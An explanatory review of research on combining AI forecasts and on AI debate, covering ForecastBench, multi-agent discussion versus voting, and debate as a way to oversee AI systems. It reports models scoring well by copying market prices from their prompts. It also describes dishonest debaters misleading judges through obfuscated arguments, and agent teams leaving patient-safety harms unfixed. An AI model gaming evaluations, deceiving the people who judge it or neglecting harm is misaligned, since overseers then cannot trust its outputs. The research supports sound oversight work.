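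Different models can still be a better source of variety than repeated answers from one. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate people's weights, objects' weights and product prices from photographs, with 100 items of each kind. The median of one answer from each model was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. On the two weight tasks, they also drew 75 answers per photograph from each model at various levels of randomness, but this did not significantly improve the results. In one example, two models guessed too low and the third too high, so the median was nearer the truth than it could have been with three copies of any one of them. A single model sometimes did better than the median on a task, but no model did so consistently. Talebirad and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that the models' errors were only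 weakly correlated, and estimating a weight from a photograph is very different from forecasting an election.

### Have human crowds absorbed the models' errors?

If forecasters consult the same few models, the human crowd could lose its independence too, and averaging people's forecasts with models' forecasts would then cancel less error. Spiro looked for this loss of independence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that November with its first after 1 February 2023, and checked whether the crowd had moved towards the forecasts the models later gave.

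The crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, which Spiro collected in 2025. But both were also moving towards the correct answer as news came in. After an adjustment for the outcome, the crowd had moved only about 2% of the way towards the models, which was indistinguishable from zero.

This is weak evidence that people remained independent. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The second reading also came barely two months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters can have been using it routinely. And Metaculus users had little reason to defer to the three models, because the users' crowd forecast was far more accurate than any of the models' forecasts.

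A comparison by topic suggests influence in the other direction, from people to models. Before ChatGPT's launch, the human crowd and the models overestimated the chance of "yes" most on largely the same topics (a correlation of 0.87 across five topics). Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a person who checks a forecast against a model may mistake a shared bias for confirmation. Five topics are too few to establish this, but the hypothesis is worth testing. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, though that change could easily have been chance.

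### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting systems. Half its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

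The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and has an ensemble of models make forecasts. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final number, whereas a median would use only the forecasts. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median.

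The superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, so they and Cassi's system had answered different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from that of the forecast, which shows how far each forecaster beat or trailed the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on a forecasting forum, gives the results as of August. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so they beat the market by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on its own questions.

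This comparison works only if beating the market by a given amount is equally hard on both sets of questions. Dominus found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so the mix of prices could matter. Reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the wider mix changed their margin by less than 0.001. This adjusts for how uncertain the market was, but doesn't show whether markets were as easy to beat in 2026 as in 2024.

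Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticised the announcement a week later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections can be checked. It objects that the human forecasts in the comparison are a two-year-old snapshot, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, described in the previous section, working in teams made forecasters considerably more accurate. ForecastBench uses the superforecasters' median, which gives them the benefit of pooling but not of exchanging evidence.

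Good Judgment also disputes that market questions require judgement about novel events. One of the institute's example questions was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can approach with a climate database.

The Forecasting Research Institute had conceded much of this in its announcement. It said that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also announced a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment replied that another one-off round would also become outdated, and asked for a continuing contest with updates. It also cited the professionals' large lead in Metaculus's tournaments as evidence in people's favor, but the spring and summer results have since made that argument out of date.

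### When the forecast is the market's

On market questions, ForecastBench includes a recent market price in the prompt, so a model can score well by repeating it. If the price is 36% and the model answers 37%, its Brier score will be about as good as the market's, whether or not the model could have made a sensible forecast without seeing the price.

Good Judgment pointed out that, in the Forecasting Research Institute's own published results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Good Judgment also described a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. The system's explanations for its forecasts cited market-based trackers.

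The clearest evidence comes from running the same models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus collected 30 pairs of these runs from ForecastBench's baseline models, and the price improved the score in 29 of them. ForecastBench reports an index of 100(1 − √*B*), where *B* is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores about 50. The table also lists the Brier score implied by each index value.

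| Forecast on market questions | Index | Implied Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The price from the prompt, copied exactly | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The baseline models were barely better than a constant forecast of 50% unless they were given the market price. Having the price made them look competent, but they would have scored higher by copying it unchanged.

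Dominus then tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Dominus says the 442 lost to the price they were shown, but this overstates the result, because the scoring rule uses the price on the day the forecasts were due and the price in the prompt was ten days older. On the published leaderboard, 88% of entries scored no better than the newer price, and 75% scored no better than the older one.

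Copying alone can't explain the top results, because ForecastBench subtracts the market's error. An entry that copied even the newer price would have a margin of zero, and Cassi's system had a margin of 0.022, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.040. Dominus argues that this result needs no correction for the 527 tests, because the Forecasting Research Institute had named Cassi's system beforehand. But the institute named it because it was leading the same leaderboard, on many of the same questions, so it may have been chosen partly through luck. The superforecasters' margin is less open to this objection, since they were the human benchmark from the start.

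The superforecasters were also given the market price for all 90 market questions in their set, and one of them wrote that the current figure of 36% was "about right". So the copying problem doesn't give the machines an unfair advantage over the people in this comparison, but it means that both scores measure how much a forecaster can add to a price.

Dominus proposes that ForecastBench's leaderboard show the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price. Dominus also notes that the institute had already disclosed the advantage of seeing the price, and that it publishes a version of the leaderboard without the models that saw it. When asked about the scoring, the institute said that the market price on the due date is the right comparison for tournament systems because they have their own tools.

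A model that copies a market price can score well on a leaderboard but adds little to a combined forecast. Suppose a market price implies a 60% chance of an event, and three models that have seen this price answer 59%, 60% and 62%. All four sources may have excellent records, but their average of 60.25% reflects little more than one judgement. If a fifth forecaster has independent evidence for 30%, an equal-weighted average gives the market's estimate and its near-copies four-fifths of the weight. An organiser who takes the agreement among the first four as a sign of separate evidence, and so extremizes the average (moves it further from 50%), makes the error from this overweighting larger.

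## Models that discuss a question before they vote

Discussing a question, like seeing a market price in the prompt, can make models' answers less independent, because each model reads the others' answers before giving its final one. But the models also see each other's reasons, so a sound argument might lead those that were wrong to correct their answers.

### How a discussion runs

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the procedure that most later work follows:

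1. An operator puts the same question to several agents, which are usually separate copies of one model. Each writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. The operator shows each agent the other agents' replies and asks for an updated answer.
3. The operator repeats the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer wins.

The agents answer independently only in the first step. From the second step on, each answer depends on what the other agents wrote, so one agent's mistake can spread.

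In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent got 225 gems by trial and error, while the other calculated 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. After reading this calculation, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds, and answered 560. In the next round it agreed on 595.

Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of discussion. On arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 67% of the time, a majority vote 69% and a discussion 82%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. Each test had only 100 problems, so discussion's four-point lead over voting on GSM8K could easily be chance.

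Some groups reached the right answer even though every agent had started with a wrong one, which a vote on the starting answers could not have done. Other groups settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

### Discussion against a plain vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit comes from discussion and how much from simply having several answers. They ran five agents on seven benchmarks with two small models. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72%, the best discussion setting 74%, and a plain vote over the five agents' first answers 77%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%.

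When every Qwen agent read every other agent's replies, the average fell from 74% after two rounds of discussion to 71% after five. When one central agent collected the replies and wrote the update, the average was only 66% to 67%.

The vote's lead with Qwen depends on one benchmark of 100 arithmetic problems, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the discussion setting that did best overall was right 76% of the time. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and discussion 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is left out.

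Scoring methods may explain part of the disagreement with the 2023 results. Choi and colleagues told agents to end with their answer in a fixed format, so that a program could find it reliably. On GSM8K, the vote scored 94.0% and discussion 88.7%. With the 2023 method of extracting answers, the vote scored 67.0% and discussion 75.3%. Some of the apparent benefit of discussion may therefore have come from replies that were easier for the scoring program to read.

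### Why counting answers doesn't help the average agent

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent keeps a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. In the model, an agent's belief in the right answer is its chance of answering correctly, which starts at 60%. If *k* of the five answer correctly, every agent's new belief is (3 + *k*)/10.

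| Right answers among five | Chance of this happening | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 8% | 40% |
| 2 | 23% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 60% |
| 4 | 26% | 70% |
| 5 | 8% | 80% |

On average, three of the five answers are right, so the expected new belief is still 60%. In general, let *a* be the weight on the right answer, *w* the total weight, *n* the number of agents and *p* = *a*/*w* the current belief. The expected belief after one round is

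$$\frac{a+np}{w+n}=\frac{pw+np}{w+n}=p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. In this model, a particular discussion may move towards the truth or away from it, but the average change is zero.

The vote can still get worse. In the example, a majority of the first five answers is right 68.3% of the time. If all five agents answer again with their new beliefs, the majority is right only 66.7% of the time. The average agent is as accurate as before, but the agents' beliefs now move together, which raises their error correlation from 0 to 0.05 and makes the five answers equivalent to about 4.2 independent ones.

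The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. It also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, as happens when identical agents all read each other. The gem example violates the first assumption because one agent could check the other's calculation and find its own mistake.

The data only partly fit the theorem. Over five rounds, the average Qwen agent's accuracy barely changed on most benchmarks, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. These figures also appear to start after the first exchange, because the paper numbers the answers agents gave before any discussion as round 0. On arithmetic, a lone Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, while the average agent in round 1 was right only 54% of the time.

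The theorem doesn't predict such a large drop, and agreement on wrong answers can't be the main cause. After round 2, the vote was still right on 76% of the arithmetic problems, although the average agent was right on only 49%, so the failures must have been scattered. The limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per reply may have cut off some agents before they answered.

If neutral counting is the problem, discussion should improve when right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested this by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, average accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary discussion. An operator can't do this without already knowing the answers.

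They also tried two practical substitutes. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority, and in the other, each agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. These raised the five-round average to 75% and 76%, compared with 77% from voting at the start. Both methods work by pulling agents back towards a majority answer, which the operator could have had without any discussion.

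### The same number of answers

A discussion uses more computation than a vote over the agents' first answers. To make the comparison more even, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared three agents discussing for three rounds with a vote over nine answers produced in isolation. Across 23 open models and four benchmarks, a single agent averaged 80.4%, discussion 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Agents in the discussion processed 3.4 times as many tokens as those in the vote, because they had to reread each other's replies.

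Discussion improved on the agents' first answers. In a separate test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after one round, then stayed flat through five rounds. Agents also changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse (7.6% of cases against 4.0%), so real discussions can do better than the martingale model predicts. But collecting more answers from agents working alone helped at least as much.

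Using different models didn't change this. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams, each with three different models. The teams averaged 88.4% after discussion, while a vote over nine isolated answers from the same models averaged 89.4%. The vote did better even though mixed teams overturned a wrong first-round majority 64% of the time, compared with 43% for teams of identical models.

A technical fault at first made discussion look worse than it was. As the transcripts grew, some models ran out of room to write an answer, and the scoring program counted their empty replies as wrong. In one comparison, discussion trailed by 1.8 points before this was fixed and by almost nothing afterward.

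### Deciding what happened on Kalshi

Most of these benchmarks have answers that an agent can derive or recall. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested discussion on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. The events were over, and the models used the same search results to decide whether each question should resolve yes or no.

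The abstract and methods list the three models as GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. The results tables list GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 nano, so it is unclear which OpenAI model produced the results.

| Answer | Without discussion | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 82.3% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.4% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.2% | 76.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% | 76.1% |
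| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.4% | not reported |

The confidence-weighted vote beat the best single model by one percentage point, or 12 questions. Discussion seems to have lowered accuracy much more than voting raised it. Kota attributes the drop to "persuasive error propagation", in which one model's confident but wrong answer leads another to abandon a correct one.

Kota's own counts of revised answers don't support that explanation. In the second round, models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two. Reversing those changes gives an average first-round accuracy of 75.9%, compared with 82.0% for the same models in the run without discussion. Almost all of the drop in accuracy was therefore present before any model had read another's answer.

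The two runs used different first-round prompts, which may be the cause, though Kota did not test this. The study is good evidence that this particular exchange achieved very little, but it doesn't show that discussion lowers accuracy by six or seven points.

It also shows why operators should be careful with agreement reached through discussion. When all three models agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time. When they agreed only after reading each other's reasoning, they were right 57% of the time, hardly better than the 53% on questions where they never agreed. The questions they first disagreed on were probably harder, but discussion made the models agree on some of them without making the answers reliable.

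### Conformity between models

An agent conforms when it adopts an answer because other agents hold it, regardless of their reasons. Du and colleagues found their agents fairly "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. Prompts that encouraged agents to trust their own solutions led to longer discussions and better final answers. When copies of the model gave different answers about a fact, they soon settled on one, but when all the copies started with the same answer, it was very hard to get an agent to change it.

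Converging on a shared answer helps if the answer is right and does harm if it is a shared false belief. Choi and colleagues cite work by Estornell and Liu in which groups converged on the majority opinion even when it was a common misconception.

How much models conform depends partly on their instructions. When Kota told models to change an answer only if they found a specific error in their own reasoning, the models kept 97.5% of their answers. This instruction protects correct answers from social pressure, but it may also protect wrong ones. Conformity can raise accuracy when the first majority is usually right, as the two majority-following rules did for Choi and colleagues, but it then adds nothing to what a vote would have given.

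### When discussion has beaten a vote

The clearest gains come from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who made two changes to the usual procedure in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. First, they drew ten initial answers and kept five that differed as much as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of groups containing at least one right answer from 79% to 91%. Second, they trained the model to attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to its answers and to consider the other agents' confidence. The training rewarded correct answers and, through a log score, accurate confidence.

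Choosing varied answers discards information about how often the model gave each one, so the agents need another way to recognise the right answer, which confidence can provide. Suppose the agents in the worked example count a confident answer twice. If only right answers are given confidently, the expected belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 68% in one round. If only wrong answers are, it falls to 51%. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief drifts towards the truth in this kind of model when higher confidence goes with being right.

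With both changes, discussion beat a plain vote on every reported test for two small models, by between 0.2 and 7.1 percentage points. On GPQA's hard science questions, which were left out of training, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 36.1% for Qwen and from 29.0% to 35.2% for Llama. But the discussing agents had extra training and produced many more answers than the five that went into the vote. A fairer test would compare discussion with a plain vote by the trained model, using the same number of samples.

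Other positive results are smaller or less consistent. The method in *Hear Both Sides* (2026) selects which messages to pass on so that agents see differing views, and it beat a majority vote in most comparisons. In 2025, Choi and colleagues gave agents different professional roles and found that discussion scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for a vote, a difference of five questions out of 272.

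Assigning roles to models does not reliably create useful disagreement. Ferreira and colleagues found that assigned personalities generally made small models less accurate. Teams with three nearly identical personalities lost four to seven points on three of the benchmarks, and teams with very different ones lost less. Mixing different models isn't reliable either. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed teams scored between the best and worst teams that used a single model.

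The more successful methods start with different answers or keep different answers under consideration, so the right one is more likely to be among them. The largest gains also needed a way to tell which answer to trust, and Zhu and colleagues had to train their models on questions with known answers to get one. Where agents can check each other's reasoning, as in the gem problem, that reasoning may serve the same purpose.

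### No reward for dissent

In the standard procedure, the operator records one answer for the whole group and doesn't score the agents separately. An agent therefore gains nothing by being the only one that is right or by finding a flaw in the majority's reasoning, and it loses nothing by going along with a mistake. In a prediction market, by contrast, a trader who correctly bets against the crowd makes money.

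Rewards affect a finished model only through its earlier training and its prompt. Zhu and colleagues' training rewarded individual agents for being right, but an agent earned the same reward for copying a correct answer as for finding it. The training therefore gave agents no special reason to contribute evidence that the others lacked.

A related problem arises when agents divide up a job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had teams of one manager and eight programmers build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the goals for safety and cost could not both be met. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for programs built by a single agent. With two of the other four models, the gap was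 five points or less.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or fix the harm they found. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. The gap fell to 4 points when the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, and the evidence for the explanation was weaker on a second programming task.

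Group chat and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to give the team a written safety specification. The agents in these teams divided up the work instead of all answering the same question, so the result doesn't show that agents in a discussion fail to check each other's answers. But it is a reason to test whether a discussion improves when one agent is assigned to check the group's answer.

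## Debate between two models before a judge

In a judged debate, one model attacks another model's answer and earns a reward if the attack succeeds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. A person who can't tell whether a long answer is right may still be able to settle one narrow disagreement about it. The rules are short:

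1. Two models receive the same question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
2. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one model's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

The verdict serves as a training signal. After training, a user can take a model's opening answer and skip the debate.

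### Narrowing a false claim to one step

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose a proposer claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. The judge has no time to count them but can add and can check whether a single number is prime. In each round, the proposer splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half. The two counts must add up to the total the proposer claimed for the whole range. A challenger then picks the half with the false count.

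| Disputed range | Proposer's count | True count | Proposer's split | Challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 50–51 |
| 50–51 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 51 |

The dispute now depends on whether 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 = 3 × 17, and the challenger wins. The proposer could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but because the counts must add up, at least one of the two halves always has a false count. If the proposer had started with 18 and counted honestly, the challenger would have had no false half to pick.

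Six rounds are enough for 64 numbers, and about 30 for a billion. The debate stays short because nobody examines the halves that the challenger does not dispute. This works only if the challenger knows which half is wrong.

### What the complexity result proves

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. It could fail, for example, if the judge already believes the lie or lacks a concept needed to see the flaw.

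They also offer a theorem about an idealised version. It replaces the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one model can hand *H* a piece of evidence to check, *H* can settle the problems in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs. An opponent who can reply makes harder questions accessible. The answer to question *q* is now "yes" if the first debater has an opening statement that leads to a win whatever the opponent says:

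$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Examples include counting primes and finding the best move in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It doesn't show that training would produce such debaters, or that a person or a language model would be a good enough judge. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity arguments as "analogies only".

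The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A judge program saw six pixels of each image, while two debaters saw all of it. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about a pixel's value, which made lying harder than it is in ordinary language.

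### What happens to shared errors

Voting and averaging work by cancelling errors, so copies of one model add little. In a debate, one sound objection can instead defeat an answer that every other participant would have voted for, if the objector gains by raising it and the judge can recognise that it is sound. Irving and colleagues even recommend two copies of the same model, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that a weaker one couldn't refute.

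Debate can still fail to correct shared errors. If both copies have learned the same wrong date for a treaty, they will give the same date, and neither will dispute it. An organiser can assign one copy to argue against the date, but that copy has no information showing that the date is wrong, so it can win only by sounding convincing. A judge that has learned the same wrong date may also reject a correct objection.

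A short calculation shows how much damage each problem can do. Among the proposer's wrong answers, let *m* be the share in which the critic misses the mistake. Suppose the judge accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* if the critic raises no objection, and with probability *b* if the critic does object. The share of wrong answers that get through is

$$ma+(1-m)b$$

With *a* at 90%, *b* at 20% and *m* at 10%, 27% of wrong answers get through. That becomes 62% if the critic shares most of the proposer's false beliefs, raising *m* to 60%. It becomes 72% if the critic is good but the judge shares the false beliefs, raising *b* to 70%. Debate therefore needs a critic that can often see the proposer's particular mistakes, but it doesn't need the debaters' errors to be independent in general.

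### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong, but neither can find the flaw. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments, after it had come up in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with another example about primes.

Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and the proposer claims that it is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to see that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one. The proposer divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The challenger knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which. If only one range contains a factor each time, the challenger guesses correctly one time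 in ten. After six rounds of splitting, the chance that every guess was correct is one in a million, so the dishonest proposer almost always wins.

In this example, the judge could run the fast test. Debate can fail when the debaters have good grounds for knowing that an answer is wrong but can't turn those grounds into something the judge can check.

### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, a prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then has to dispute one of these probabilities as too high or too low, so the challenger no longer has to find the flaw.

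In the factoring example, the estimator can report that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with each range equally likely. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't identify any of these probabilities as badly wrong.

The rewards work as follows. Let *p* be the estimator's probability for the subclaim that the prover picks, and let *s* be 1 if the prover calls it too low and −1 if the prover calls it too high. The next round produces a verdict *v* on the subclaim, 1 for true and 0 for false. This verdict comes from the estimator's probabilities for the subclaim's own parts or, in the last round, from human judgement. The prover receives

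$$s\,(v-p)$$

times a factor that grows from round to round, and the estimator loses the same amount. If the subclaim really is true with probability *p*, the expected reward is zero whichever direction the prover chooses. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's opening estimate. Against a good estimator, this is nearly all the prover can expect to earn, so answering truthfully is its best strategy.

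An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the right answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this claim, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A proof that needs all of its 20 steps has a ρ of 20. An estimator could give each step of a correct proof a 95% chance of being right and still rate the proof as certain to fail, if its estimates imply that exactly one step is wrong. The honest prover would then be unable to point to a large error in the estimate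 for any step.

Stability also affects how strong the training signal is. If the debate splits claims three levels deep, an honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ⁴, which is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/160,000 when ρ is 20.

When no stable argument exists, the method may reject true claims, but the estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average. This protection has a price. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for *q* subclaims per step, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to find one in practice, because the construction uses the correct answers. (The first version of the main theorem contained an error, which a July 2026 revision fixed by changing the definition of stability.)

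### Contested claims and the choice of consultant

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later work. Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that debate helped. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues showed the judge the whole problem, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and found smaller benefits. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything. This suggests that some of the benefit in the first study came from debaters quoting the hidden text.

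*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. The study recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged several claims, sometimes after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o and sometimes after talking to a single GPT-4o consultant. The models had reference sources, and the judges could ask the models questions.

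The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across as many consultancy sessions. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was under five points, which could be due to chance.

The size of these leads depends on how the researchers set up the consultant. They assigned it an answer at random, so it argued for the wrong one about half the time. Going by Rahman and colleagues' counts, human judges were right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the right answer and in 37% of those where it argued for the wrong one. If the consultant chose its own side and chose correctly 70% of the time, the same judges would be right about 70% of the time, matching debate. This assumes they would trust the consultant exactly as much as before.

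An AI judge can make consultancy look even worse. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions an experiment in which the judge believed the lone consultant about 90% of the time. If the judge believed right and wrong consultants equally often, and consultants were randomly assigned the right or wrong answer, its accuracy would be 50%, whatever it knew.

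### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answers a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of it says whether it agrees. Neither has to defend an assigned position. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem, then judges whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, the first model argues for its own answer without a critic.

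The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 (could be chance) |
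| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the third row fell to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the first three pairs, judges usually worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one to rely on. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. In a June 2026 rewrite of a post about this work, they described the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

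The critic's first comment produced almost all of the gain. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange.

These results also give some indirect evidence about shared errors. The critic erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers, and in the pairs where it helped, the judge was about as accurate as the critic. When a copy of the proposer missed the proposer's mistake, the judge probably often missed it too. But Elasky and colleagues didn't test critics from other developers, so some of these mistakes may have been hard for any model to spot.

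In *When does debate help a weak judge*, the proposer and critic could both win, so the setup didn't test the zero-sum incentive. In the comments, the researchers agreed with a reader that their form of debate was not adversarial.

### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) returned to assigning each debater a position. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known facts in science and technology, such as US policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The researchers collected 507 decisions from people across several conditions. About half of the people began with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

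| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | no |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | no |

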